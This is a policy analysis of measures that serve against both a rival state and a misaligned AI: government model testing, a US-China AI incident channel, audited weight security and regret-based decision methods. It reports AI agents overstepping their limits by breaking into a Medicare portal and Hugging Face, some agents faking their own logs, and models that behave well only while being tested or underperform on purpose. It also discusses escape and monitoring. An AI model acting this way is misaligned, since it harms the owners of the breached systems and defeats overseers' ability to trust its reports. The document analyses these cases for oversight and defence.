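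Applying the same publication rule to every model would address much of this. CAISI could release a summary for each model it tests, from any country, within a fixed time after the model becomes public, and remove only details that would help an attacker. It should also publish its methods and explain how it chooses models for comparison. Joint tests with UK AISI are a good check because UK AISI has its own staff and budget, though the British government may not want to embarrass the US government.

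The director of testing also needs some protection, such as a fixed term, and a separate office could promote American AI abroad. The FRONTIER Act would not provide this separation, since the Commerce Secretary would both appoint the new Under Secretary and decide on emergency orders. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) goes further by proposing a separate body to accredit and fund evaluators, because safety claims still rest on tests by developers or firms they choose.

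### Making room for loss of control

CAISI is supposed to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The list of tasks that MeriTalk published does not include loss of control. CAISI has only about 20 people, so work on hidden aims would have to compete with urgent requests from defence and intelligence officials, who will usually want to know about the latest Chinese model first.

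The requirement that a risk be "demonstrable" is less of a barrier than it was before July 2026, because agents that break into another company have demonstrated a risk. Still, an agency should be able to study what could cause an accident before one happens.

Congress could settle the matter in the bill that would establish CAISI in law. The FRONTIER Act lists a model "evading control" of its developer or user among the ways a catastrophe could occur, and the CAISI bill could adopt the same words. It could also reserve a share of staff and computing power, perhaps a third, for tests of what models do unprompted, and require CAISI to report each year how it used them. A reserved share would be more reliable than a promise to run these tests, because the first emergency would otherwise pull all the staff away from them.

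### Models that behave differently when tested

A model's ability to recognise a test weakens tests for misalignment more than tests for abilities a rival could exploit. A hostile state will try hard to get the most out of a model, and testers can do the same, which gives them some protection against a model that underperforms. They have less protection against one that behaves well only while they are watching. A test that finds no harmful inclinations is therefore weaker evidence than one that finds no dangerous abilities.

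More realistic tests would help. The live internet is the most convincing environment available, but UK AISI's summer runs show why testers should be reluctant to use it. A detailed private copy of part of the internet, with working websites and simulated users, would be safer, though building one would cost more than CAISI can now afford.

Testers should also compare a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in real work. This requires access to the model's internal activity and the company's logs. Embedded evaluators sometimes get this access, and government testers could demand it under a legal right of access. The FRONTIER Act would supply further evidence by requiring companies to report deception that occurs outside tests designed to provoke it. If companies reported several such incidents with a model that had passed every government test, CAISI would know that the tests were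 flawed.

### Helping one side race

A government that can measure AI precisely can use the measurements to build more powerful AI. CAISI's agreements are meant to encourage product improvements, and a developer or an American intelligence agency can use tests of where a model fails at hacking to decide what to train next. Estimates of China's lag can also intensify the race, because some officials will see an eight-month lead as one they must not lose, while others will see it as time for caution.

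CAISI can't avoid this entirely, because a tester who finds a weakness has to describe it to someone, but CAISI can limit what it passes on. A developer needs to know that its model helped with a forbidden task and how to prevent that, but not how to make the model better at the tasks it failed. CAISI could also bar staff who run the safety tests from working on military or intelligence projects that use the same models, and record every request from other agencies for its test environments.

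Publishing test methods would also make the expertise less of a national asset. British, Chinese and independent researchers could then run similar tests on their own models. But developers could also train models to pass the tests. CAISI could publish the procedure and scoring rules but keep the current tasks secret, releasing them only once it has replaced them. For the most dangerous subjects, such as biological weapons, even old tasks should stay secret.

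## An AI incident channel between the United States and China

Testing makes AI agents less likely to break into other people's computers, but agents did so repeatedly in 2026. If the computers are in another country, the victim has to work out whether a foreign government ordered the attack. If the victim wrongly blames a government, an accident with a misaligned system could become a conflict between states. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. The channel could help in both rivalry and misalignment futures, but most of the details it needs to work are still missing.

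### An OpenAI agent in an Australian health portal

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs one such break-in from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government released on 23 November. Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards was researching medical spending. It tried to get non-public data from a government health institute and failed. It then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and found a way to run commands on the server without a password. It read parts of internal program files, listed other files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

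The Australian prime minister's office learned of this three months later:

| Stage | Dates in 2026 | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI records the breach internally | 19 June to 12 August | Up to 54 days |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 days |
| Security staff read the email | 10 to 11 September | Almost 36 hours |
| The prime minister's office hears about it | 11 to 19 September | 8 days |

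OpenAI had emailed an address meant for security tips from the public. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'*. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reported that he also accepted that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email.

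### The same break-in between rivals

Australia is an American ally, and it learned of the breach from the company responsible. Suppose the agent had instead been researching Chinese electricity prices and had entered a grid operator's network, where Chinese security staff noticed it first. They would have seen a program on American computers exploit a flaw, look for non-public data and test whether it could write files, all of which a spy might do to prepare for a later attack.

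Washington might honestly deny involvement because the company had not noticed the break-in or had not reported it. If Beijing then traced the traffic to an American company, the denial would look like a lie. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, says it is unclear how either government would assure the other that such an intrusion was not a deliberate attack.

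*When AI Escapes*, by interruptrr, reports that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company announced the attack on the 16th and OpenAI admitted responsibility less than a week later. A few days of uncertainty about who was responsible is tolerable between two companies but might be too long in a military crisis.

An attack by a Chinese model on an American target would be even harder to attribute. Anyone can download China's leading open-weight models, so an American hospital that identified the model attacking it would still not know who was running it or in which country.

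AI can also mislead the people who interpret a rival's behaviour. *Beijing and Washington agree to talk about an AI hotline* (Kahn, 2026) relays a CNN report that the US military nearly seized a Chinese ship in the Middle East earlier in the year. An AI-generated intelligence report had wrongly suggested that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons components to Iran. The military caught the error only after it had launched aircraft with armed personnel. Asking Beijing might have exposed the mistake sooner, but American officials would have had to believe the answer.

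### What the two governments announced

The United States and China agreed to an AI dialogue at their May summit in Beijing, according to the South China Morning Post (2026). On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. Bessent said the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (SecurityWeek, *US Proposes AI Incident Alert System in Talks With China, Bessent Says*, 2026). Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington that week and in Shenzhen on 19 November.

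The American and Chinese accounts of these meetings mostly agree, but differ in how much they claim:

| Measure | American account | Chinese account | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue | "Established" in September, next exchange by November | Agreed to establish it, next round in November | Created by agreement; the leaders have since discussed AI |
| Incident channel | Agreed to establish it | Agreed to establish it | Announced, with no public sign that it is operating |
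| Exchange of practice on testing models before release | Bessent expected it in November | Xi called more generally for coordination on AI safety risks | Announced as a plan |
| Human control of military decisions | Both leaders agreed to it in Shenzhen, according to Bessent | Xi said AI should always remain under human control | Depends largely on Bessent's spoken account |

The September wording comes from the White House fact sheet in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) and from Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). The White House said both sides would call the technology "super intelligence", but Xinhua still called it AI. The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

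The military commitment is the least certain of the four. Bessent described it on CNBC the day after the Shenzhen meeting. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him saying that people should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, but also that AI should not act alone in "major military actions". A cyber operation or a single drone strike might fall under the first phrase but not the second. Xi's statement, as relayed in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), was about AI in general.

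Even a firm rule on human control would not prevent every AI-related clash. In the incident with the Chinese ship, people apparently made the decision to launch the aircraft, but they based it on a false report.

### Which incidents to report, and to whom

Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the agreement leaves open what counts as an incident and what each side would have to tell the other. The investor Stephen Wu asked in The Straits Times article whether "incident" covers a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash. A theft report would usually be an accusation against the other side, so it belongs in a different channel. The most useful definition to start with would cover only cases where an AI agent has entered a system in the other country without anyone ordering it to.

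The definition of an incident should not require serious damage. Services Australia rated the impact of the Medicare breach as low, but a similar intrusion into a power grid could alarm a rival long before it caused any damage. A definition this broad would cover many cases. OpenAI alone has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. The governments could reserve urgent notices for incidents in military, government, energy and banking systems, and exchange a monthly list of the rest. The country where the operator is based should be responsible for reporting, even if the model came from elsewhere.

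Each side also needs a named office, staffed at all hours, that can reach both company engineers and senior officials. Choosing these offices may be politically awkward. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* explains that the United States has long avoided treating China's defence minister as an appropriate counterpart to its own defence secretary. But the two offices do not have to match. Under a 1987 agreement to reduce nuclear risks, the United States put its centre in the State Department and the Soviet Union put its own in the defence ministry.

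An American office could pass on only what American companies told it. In November Trump's AI task force was still discussing standards for developers to report safety incidents, and the administration had not announced any mandatory reporting, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'*. A 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about cyber threats was also due to lapse in early December. If companies have no legal duty to report, Beijing could warn Washington about an American AI agent before any American company does.

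### How soon a warning has to arrive

A deadline for notice would have shortened only part of the delay in the Medicare case. The FRONTIER Act proposes that incidents be reported to the US government within 72 hours of discovery. If the same limit had applied to OpenAI's warning to Australia, Australia would have heard by about 15 August, nearly four weeks earlier than it did but still 57 days after the break-in.

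A deadline therefore needs monitoring that catches incidents quickly. Kwon says OpenAI now monitors models in real time during training and triggers an alarm if they use the internet in a way they should not. The company told the New South Wales government about a later hack within 48 hours. That is much better, but one case does not show that the monitoring catches everything.

The first notice can be short, but it needs to give the time of the intrusion, the system affected, the internet addresses the agent used and whether the agent is still active. A fuller explanation can follow several days later. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI had delayed because it wanted more facts, and had learned that it is better to inform people "even with partial information".

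### Why a rival should believe the warning

A government could order an attack and then blame an AI agent. After the Hugging Face break-in, ethicists warned that companies might avoid accountability by blaming "rogue" algorithms, according to the Los Angeles Times article *OpenAI bot's rogue attack rattles industry leaders, policymakers and consumers* (2026). Intelligence agencies would have an even stronger motive than companies to shift blame this way.

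How much a warning is worth depends on how often attackers send false ones. Suppose that of 100 serious intrusions, 20 are accidents and 80 are deliberate. These numbers are invented:

| | Warnings after 20 accidents | Warnings after 80 attacks | Chance that a warning describes a real accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers rarely send warnings (5%) | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Attackers often send warnings (50%) | 10 | 40 | 20% |

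In the second case the warning tells the victim nothing, because 20% of all the intrusions were accidents anyway.

Warnings are most believable when they arrive before the victim has noticed anything, because a spy who reports an undetected break-in loses the access that made it worthwhile. A spy who claims innocence after the break-in is detected loses much less. A short deadline for warnings therefore makes them more credible as well as faster.

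The victim can also check a warning against its own records. OpenAI offered Services Australia supporting evidence, and the agency searched its logs for anything the agent had done that the company had not reported. In a case between rivals, the sender could state when it would shut the agent down, and the victim could see whether the traffic stopped then. This would confirm that the sender controlled the agent, but not that the intrusion was an accident.

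Proof of intent is harder to provide. A company could show the instructions it had given the agent, but a government might suspect that somebody wrote them afterwards. To reduce that suspicion, companies could regularly publish cryptographic fingerprints of their agents' logs. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from a file, and changing the file changes the code. The company could then prove that a log existed before the dispute without having published its contents. A fingerprint would not prove that the log was accurate. Some of the agents in the Hugging Face attack learned to fake their records, and a state could prepare a false log in advance.

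### Keeping secrets out of the channel

A full account of a break-in would show the victim how the attacking model works and might teach the victim's hackers a new technique. It would also show the sender which parts of the victim's network were not being monitored. Both governments would probably withhold information if the channel required that much detail.

The urgent notice can leave most of this out. To repair the damage, the victim needs to know what the agent did to its system and which flaw the agent used. It does not need the model's weights, training methods or the rest of its private reasoning. The sender should delete any copied data, close any access the agent opened, and promise not to let its own intelligence services use the flaw. The victim could not fully verify this promise, so it would still have to repair the flaw quickly.

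Exchanging methods for testing models before release raises a similar problem. American and Chinese testers could compare ways to check whether an agent stays within its task, since each country benefits if the other's agents do. Detailed results on hacking ability are riskier to share.

### Confidence without verification

An analysis in War on the Rocks (2026), a publication on defence and foreign policy, classes the dialogue and the channel as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that help rivals communicate and be more open with each other. They do not limit AI development, change the balance of power, or provide any means of verification or enforcement. They are also easy to abandon. In 2023, for example, Russia stopped sharing information about its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military transparency.

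Such channels still have value, according to the analysis, and the Cold War supplies some evidence. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and Washington used it during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973 to prevent miscalculation. In 1972 they also made an agreement to reduce the risk of incidents at sea. In 2013 the United States and Russia extended the work of their nuclear risk centres to cyber crises.

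The leaders who used the 1963 hotline generally knew what their own forces were doing, but a government that calls about an AI agent may know little more than the victim does. Its reassurance will be only as reliable as the company's monitoring. The kind of verification that a treaty on AI training would need could eventually provide better evidence, but a channel can begin without it.

### If nobody answers

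A channel can fail when it is most needed. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon said China had declined a US request for a call between the two defence chiefs. Leaders may refuse to talk because they are still deciding what to do or do not want to appear weak.

Written notices between duty officers would be less vulnerable to this than a telephone call between leaders. The recipient can block the addresses and start repairs without replying or conceding that the intrusion was an accident. It also helps if the offices exchange monthly lists and practise with simulated incidents, so that each side knows the system works and will recognise a real notice. None of this can force a government to read a warning or believe it, so military commanders should not treat silence as proof of hostile intent.

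### A substitute for stronger action

Kahn doubts that a hotline would do much to contain a rogue system. If an AI hacked banks around the world and copied itself to servers in many countries, a warning might help the other government protect its banks, but it would not shut the system down.

The two governments could make the channel more useful by agreeing in advance what the recipient of a warning will do. For example, each could promise to ask cloud companies on its territory to preserve the evidence and suspend accounts running a copy of the agent. The companies would need a way to confirm that a request was genuine, or a state could misuse the procedure to shut down a rival's legitimate services. Even then, the procedure would miss copies in countries that had not joined.

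Another danger is that talks replace results. War on the Rocks warns that negotiating confidence-building measures can become an end in itself. An AI arms control agreement is very unlikely for the foreseeable future, according to Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, so the channel is probably not displacing a treaty. It could more easily displace domestic action. Before the September summit, American officials suggested asking AI laboratories in both countries to "police themselves" and share information, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US, China to discuss AI safety risks, cooperation on cyberattacks*. A government that has announced a hotline may feel less pressure to require more than that.

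Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). They could use that meeting to name the two offices and set a date for the first test message. Congress would still have to require American companies to report incidents quickly enough for the channel to be useful.

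## How to test and redesign a measure for both threats

The four questions from the start can now be put to all six cases:

| Case | Against a rival state | Against a misaligned system | What it could make worse | What to add now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip location checks | Make smuggling riskier | Almost nothing by themselves | A rival's distrust of any later check | Secure keys; a register that includes domestic clusters |
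| Workload verification | Could police a limit on training | Could show whether a model stays contained | Exposure of military and commercial secrets | Money, and tests that both sides take part in |
| Chip export controls | Slow the rival down | Gain time, if the leader uses it | The leader's own untested models may arrive sooner | A binding rule on how developers use the lead |
| Weight security with outside audit | Hinders theft | Hinders escape; auditors may find hidden faults | Secrecy, if the audits lapse | Space for auditors, vetting and publication rules |
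| Government testing | Measures what an enemy could do with a model | Can reveal harmful inclinations | Results can help developers build stronger models | Legal access, and staff reserved for misalignment |
| Incident channel | Makes mistaken retaliation less likely | Speeds up warnings about a runaway agent | Attackers can pass off an attack as an accident | Named offices; a duty on companies to report |

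Most of these measures impose no duty on the country's own AI developers, whom governments find harder to restrict than foreigners. American location checks, for example, exempt domestic chips, and both CAISI and the incident channel rely on what companies choose to share.

Some measures would need more change than others to serve the second purpose. A testing body can use the same staff and computers for both. A location check needs a wider register and stronger keys. An export control can serve the second purpose only through a separate rule. The deadlines for these changes also differ. Two governments could name the offices for an incident channel within weeks, but chips need secure keys before they leave the factory.

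The table doesn't show how large each effect is, or whether a big benefit in one future is worth a harm in another. Three publications from 2026 offer ways to choose.

### Three published ways to choose

Fist and colleagues selected their 23 "low-regret" recommendations for the Institute for Progress using five criteria. A measure should:

1. apply only to AI development that could cause serious and irreversible harm;
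2. slow the spread of existing AI abilities as little as possible, and preferably speed it up;
3. cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if AI never automates AI research or the risks of this prove small;
4. not put more cautious laboratories and countries at a systematic disadvantage;
5. not create a new regulatory body that somebody is likely to misuse.

The criteria assume that a government can prepare for danger without yet deciding whether to slow AI down. The fourth also assumes that analysts know which developers are cautious. Tighter chip controls are on the list because a longer American lead would give more time, but they meet the fourth criterion only if American developers are at least as careful as Chinese ones. The Chinese government would dispute that, and so might Americans who have followed the incidents of 2026. The controls are also hard to reconcile with the first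 criterion because they block harmless uses of a chip along with dangerous ones.

A second approach is to avoid heavy regulation for now and build the government's ability to regulate well later. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) bases this approach on four assumptions: AI might transform society within ten years as much as the industrial revolution did, nobody knows what such AI systems will be like, governments will have to oversee them in some way, and the necessary institutions take years to build. Its recommendations include reporting duties, whistleblower protection, security for model weights and better pay for government specialists.

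Winter and Bullock argue that governments should spend almost without limit on such preparation, because a 5% chance of helping would justify the cost of a measure even if it had a 95% chance of being useless. This is reasonable when the worst outcome is wasted money, but not when a measure could also do damage, because a 5% chance of helping may come with a 10% chance of making things worse. They partly recognise this, since they warn against counterproductive rules and leave wider emergency powers off their list because a government could abuse them.

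Winter and Bullock expect resistance from libertarians who would leave AI to the market, and reply that nobody would leave nuclear weapons to it. They also expect resistance from people who want strict rules immediately, and reply that research would continue in authoritarian states and that such rules have no realistic chance of passing soon. The point about authoritarian states reflects a concern with rivalry, and it will not persuade someone whose main fear is an American AI model. The approach also will not satisfy anyone who expects dangerous AI within a year or two, since Winter and Bullock themselves say the institutions would not be ready by then.

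In RAND's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that an all-out race to AGI is itself a serious danger to the United States, and that it is driven by the expectation that whoever gets there first will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. Their strategy is to make the American AI industry more resilient and develop defences against a rival's new AI-enabled weapons, without aiming to win the race or slow it. They take the idea from the Cold War, when the nuclear rivalry became more stable.

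Relying on resilience assumes that a country could survive a rival's head start. *The Free World Must Prevail*, an essay in former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner's series *Situational Awareness*, predicts that superintelligence will give a decisive economic and military advantage. If so, surviving a rival's initial success would only postpone defeat. Resilience also raises a concern about misalignment, because backup power and spare sites that keep a model running through an enemy attack could also keep it running after its operators have lost control. A resilient data centre therefore needs a reliable way for its owners to shut it down.

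None of the three approaches would slow AI development now. That makes them easier for politicians to accept, but Lifland and others consider slowing development the most important option. Analysts measure regret against the best option on their list, so if they leave out the strongest response to misalignment, they will underestimate the regret of every other option.

### Testing a plan through its assumptions

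RAND has two older methods for finding out where a plan would fail. The simpler one, assumption-based planning, which Pavel and colleagues drew on for their scenarios, needs only a written plan and a few people willing to question it. Dewar, in *Assumption-Based Planning*, sets out five steps:

1. List the assumptions in the plan, including those nobody wrote down.
2. Pick out the assumptions that are both load-bearing, meaning that the plan fails without them, and vulnerable, meaning that events could overturn them.
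3. Choose signposts, which are events that would show an assumption is failing.
4. Find shaping actions, which make the assumption more likely to hold.
5. Find hedging actions, which prepare for its failure.

Dewar illustrates shaping and hedging actions with the example of someone who has a dinner date and an unreliable car. Repairing the car is a shaping action, and joining a motoring club that rescues stranded drivers is a hedging action.

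The most vulnerable load-bearing assumption behind using export controls to gain time is that American developers will spend that time on safety. A signpost that this assumption is failing would be companies shortening their tests while their lead grows. A shaping action would be a law requiring developers to wait before using a new model. The hedge would be to develop verification tools, so that Washington could negotiate a mutual limit if companies didn't use their lead to improve safety.

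The method has already uncovered a similar assumption in military planning. In 1987, analysts found that a proposed American doctrine assumed, without stating it, that the United States would stay ahead in advanced long-range weapons. The planners changed the doctrine to address this. Dewar admits that it is hard to measure how many surprises the method has prevented, and that no planner can foresee every way a plan might fail. The method also provides no way to compare plans.

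Robust decision making does allow such comparisons. It grew out of arguments at RAND in the 1980s about whether computer simulations of war were of any use if they could not predict one. Instead of asking a model for the most likely future, analysts run it hundreds or thousands of times with different assumptions to see how a plan performs across many futures, as Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, explain. The process is a cycle:

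1. The people affected by a decision agree on their aims, the options, the main uncertainties and a model that connects them.
2. Analysts run each option through many combinations of values for the uncertain factors.
3. They search the results for conditions that separate the successes from the failures.
4. They change the plan to deal with those conditions, and run it again.

Officials who disagree about the probability of misalignment can still take part, because they only need to agree on which futures are worth testing. But the results are no better than the model, and running a poor model a thousand times would produce a precise but unreliable answer. A water agency can test a plan for new reservoirs against decades of rainfall records, but nobody has comparable data on how a highly capable misaligned system behaves.

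Crisis exercises are a cheaper check if officials consider the same measure under both threats. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes an exercise in which participants who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage favoured a more aggressive response. RAND has also run an exercise about a robot insurgency four times (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*). An analyst could ask participants in both kinds of exercise to judge the same measure, then ask each group to criticise the other's verdict.

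### A regret calculation

The example below uses invented scores to show how to choose between measures. A score is positive if the option does better than inaction in a given future and negative if it does worse.

| Option | Score: rivalry | Score: misalignment | Regret: rivalry | Regret: misalignment | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed weight security | 8 | −6 | 0 | 13 | 13 |
| The same with audit access | 6 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
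| Safety-only rule | −3 | 7 | 11 | 0 | 11 |
| Inaction | 0 | 0 | 8 | 7 | 8 |

Closed weight security keeps out spies, but it also keeps out other people who might notice a fault. The safety-only rule slows domestic developers and doesn't account for the rival. An option's regret in a given future is the best score in that future's column minus the option's own score. In the misalignment future, the best score is 7 and closed security scores −6, so its regret is 7 − (−6) = 13.

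Security with audit access is not the best option in either future, but its maximum regret is only 3. An official who wants to avoid a very bad mistake would choose it without estimating probabilities.

An official who is willing to estimate them can compare expected scores instead. If p is the probability of the rivalry future and 1 − p that of the misalignment future, the expected scores are:

- closed security: 8p − 6(1 − p) = 14p − 6
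- security with audit access: 6p + 4(1 − p) = 2p + 4
- safety-only rule: −3p + 7(1 − p) = 7 − 10p

Security with audit access has the highest expected score whenever p is between 25% and about 83%, so two officials who put p at 30% and 80% should both choose it despite their disagreement.

### When the answer changes

These results depend on the score of 6, which assumes that auditors leak few secrets, and the score of 4, which assumes that they find most hidden faults and that the company fixes them. If leaks reduced the 6 to 1, audit access would have the highest expected score only when p was between about 43% and 59%.

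Robust decision making involves varying both assumptions at once. Suppose the misalignment score would rise from −6 to 6 if auditing led the company to fix every hidden fault, and to 0 if it led the company to fix half of them. Suppose also that auditors could remove anywhere from none to all of the 8 points that security gains against a rival. Five values for the share of faults fixed (0, 25, 50, 75 and 100%) and five for the security loss (0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 points) make 25 combinations.

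Audit access beats inaction in both futures in only eight of the 25 cases. In 15 of the 17 failures, the company fixes at most half of the faults. In the other two, the auditors cause the full loss of 8 points. An analyst who saw this pattern would first try to make companies act on what auditors find, then try to reduce leaks.

Maximum regret is also flawed because an option nobody would choose can change the ranking. Suppose someone adds a reckless project that scores 20 against the rival and −40 under misalignment. The best rivalry score is now 20, so the maximum regret of audit access rises from 3 to 14, while that of closed security stays at 13. Closed security now ranks higher, though neither measure has changed. Analysts should therefore explain why each option is on the list and repeat the calculation without the extreme ones.

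The example has also treated the two futures as alternatives, although they can occur together. Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, regard stability between rivals and lasting human control over AI as interdependent. The simplest way to represent a future with both dangers is to add the two scores:

| Option | Both dangers, warnings heeded | Both dangers, warnings ignored |
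|---|---|---|
| Closed weight security | 2 | 2 |
| The same with audit access | 10 | 0 |
| Safety-only rule | 4 | 4 |
| Inaction | 0 | 0 |

Audit access does very well if the company listens to its auditors. But a company that fears losing to a rival may ignore their warnings. The measure then keeps its 6 points against the rival but takes the full −6 from misalignment, so its total is no better than inaction. Audit access would still have the lowest maximum regret across all three futures, at 4, so a summary that gave only this figure would hide the failure. The measure needs a rule, set in advance, that the company must not use the model after a serious finding until it has dealt with the problem.

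### A procedure for redesign

An analyst who finds that a race-oriented measure fails in the misalignment future can try to repair it in five steps:

1. **Name the benefit to keep.** It should be specific enough to test. "Staying ahead of China" is too vague, while "no foreign agency can copy the weights" is something a security team can check.
2. **Find the feature that does the harm.** This is often narrower than the whole measure. Protecting weights does not hide a model's faults, but barring outsiders from the building does.
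3. **Change that feature, or offset it.** A change is usually safer, because it cannot lapse separately. Auditors who work on site change who may enter, whereas a promise to publish more information only offsets the secrecy.
4. **Fix the conditions for conversion now.** These are the parts that are slow or impossible to add later, such as keys inside chips, rooms for inspectors, legal powers and records that outsiders can trust.
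5. **Set signs that trigger a review.** Each sign needs a threshold, a person outside the programme who watches for it, and a decision that follows. "Review if circumstances change" commits nobody to anything.

The analyst should then score the new version in every future, including the one with both dangers. If it still does worse than inaction in any of them, it is not a dual-serving measure, and officials should treat it as a bet that one of the other futures will happen.

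### A secret government AGI project

Some measures are hard to redesign this way. According to Winter and Bullock, Aschenbrenner expects the US government to bar private companies from working on the most powerful AI and to spend trillions of dollars on its own project, starting in perhaps 2027 or 2028.

Supporters of a single project want to keep the benefit of a decisive lead that no rival can steal. The project would also have a safety advantage, because it would end the race among American companies. Its managers could pause for several months without losing to a domestic competitor, which no company can do today.

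The harm comes from secrecy and concentrated control. Few people could notice a fault in the model, and one chain of command would both run it and judge its safety. A rival that couldn't see how close the project was to success would have to assume the worst. These features also provide the benefit, so an analyst can't simply remove them.

Two steps could offset some of the risks of secrecy. Congress could set up a team of cleared inspectors with its own budget, a right to see everything and the power to halt work. The government could also announce the project's existence and total computing power while keeping its methods secret. Inspectors would make the model safer, but they would still be a small group working in secret, and outside researchers could not check their conclusions.

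The rival's fear is harder to offset. The essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats to attack a competitor's AI programme. Assurance is almost impossible when a project aims for a decisive advantage, because the better the project seems to be going, the more reason Beijing has to sabotage it or rush its own.

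The law that created the project would have to set the conditions for conversion, including an expiry date, the inspectors' power to halt work, and complete records in case the site later came under an international agreement. A government that waited for a crisis would probably leave these conditions out. In RAND's "Two Moonshots" exercise, some participants wanted an aggressive response that would have required bypassing the government's normal processes.

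Triggers for a review could include an overruled safety warning, an agent that leaves its assigned systems, or intelligence that a rival has begun its own crash programme. Someone outside the project would have to receive this information, but the project's secrecy rules would tend to prevent that.

Even the rivalry case for the project is fragile, because it assumes that the United States finishes first, that the advantage lasts, that no rival attacks in the meantime, and that the system obeys its owners. If each assumption independently had an 80% chance of being right, the chance that all four were right would be only 41%.

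The best redesign may therefore be a much smaller measure. Fist and colleagues want the government to build a highly secure computing cluster where companies could move a model too dangerous to keep elsewhere. Testers could also study new models there with less risk of escape. Fist and colleagues cite a RAND estimate of $37–50 million for a trial facility and $277–345 million for a larger one. The cluster would protect weights from theft without giving the government a monopoly, and outside auditors could work there from the start. It would not give the United States the decisive lead that some supporters of the original project may want.

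### "Serves both" as a selling point

Supporters of a race-oriented measure have a reason to claim that it also makes AI safer, since they lose nothing by saying so and may win over opponents. One example is the argument that chip controls allow more time for safety work.

Safety advocates do the same in reverse. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) presents resilience and risk management as sources of competitive advantage. It describes competition in AI as a marathon in which countries accumulate the gains from AI minus the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption. The argument may well be right, and having a second reason to support a measure doesn't make the measure worse. But an official persuaded only by the competitive argument may drop the safety work as soon as it appears to slow the country down.

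An analyst can test such a claim by asking supporters what they would change if misalignment turned out to be twice as likely as they had thought. Someone who wants export controls for safety should be able to name a change, such as a longer waiting period for new models. If they would change nothing, the measure is probably a safety measure in name only. People who oppose the measure should also score it, and the analyst should publish both sets of scores.

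### When the second half disappears

A package that combines a restriction with a safeguard can easily lose the safeguard. In September 2024, BIS proposed that developers of the most advanced models report their safety test results and how they protected their weights. Winter and Bullock estimated that this would require about five companies to each send an email every few months, and the companies did not object to the basic idea. The government abandoned the rule after Donald Trump revoked the executive order behind it, but chip export controls continued.

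The incentives make this likely to happen again. RAND's mathematical model of the race suggests that they will keep favouring faster development, and a safeguard that slows developers down has few powerful defenders.

In the earlier example, if q is the chance that audit access survives, the package's expected score in the misalignment future is 4q − 6(1 − q), or 10q − 6. The package beats inaction only if q is above 60%. An analyst who doubts that the audits will last should use the lower score from the start.

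Lawmakers can improve the odds by putting both halves in one law. For example, Winter and Bullock recommend that Congress override state transparency laws only in the same bill that creates federal ones. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI regulation with no federal rules to replace it, and the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1.

A law can also make the restriction expire if the safeguard is not in place by a deadline, but the threat has to be believable. No government would let its protection of model weights lapse because the auditors were late. A government would do better to withhold something the company wants, such as government contracts or permission to use a new model internally, until the auditors have access. Where possible, the safeguard should start before the restriction does.

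### Compromises too weak for either threat

Security with audit access gives up 2 points against a rival and 3 against misalignment. That seems a reasonable trade unless it takes a site's defences below the threshold needed to stop a threat, which the points may not show. For example, defences that stop criminals but not a leading intelligence service give little protection against that service. If letting auditors in weakened a site's defences that much, a determined state could take the weights, and the measure would lose most of its benefit against that state.

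Picking the measure with the lowest maximum regret can even mean choosing a nearly useless compromise. If audit access scored only 1 in each future, its maximum regret would be 7, compared with 8 for inaction, 11 for the safety-only rule and 13 for closed security. Yet whatever the probability of the rivalry future, at least one of closed security and the safety-only rule would have a higher expected score than audit access. Before comparing regrets, an analyst should therefore set the minimum that a measure must achieve against each threat and reject any version that falls short.

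If no single measure reaches both minimums, a government can use two. It could keep a few of the most sensitive systems behind very strict security, with a small team of resident inspectors, and require much wider outside access to the models that companies use every day. This costs more than a single compromise measure, and officials would have to decide which systems belong in which group. They should review that decision regularly, because a company might try to avoid scrutiny by calling every model sensitive.
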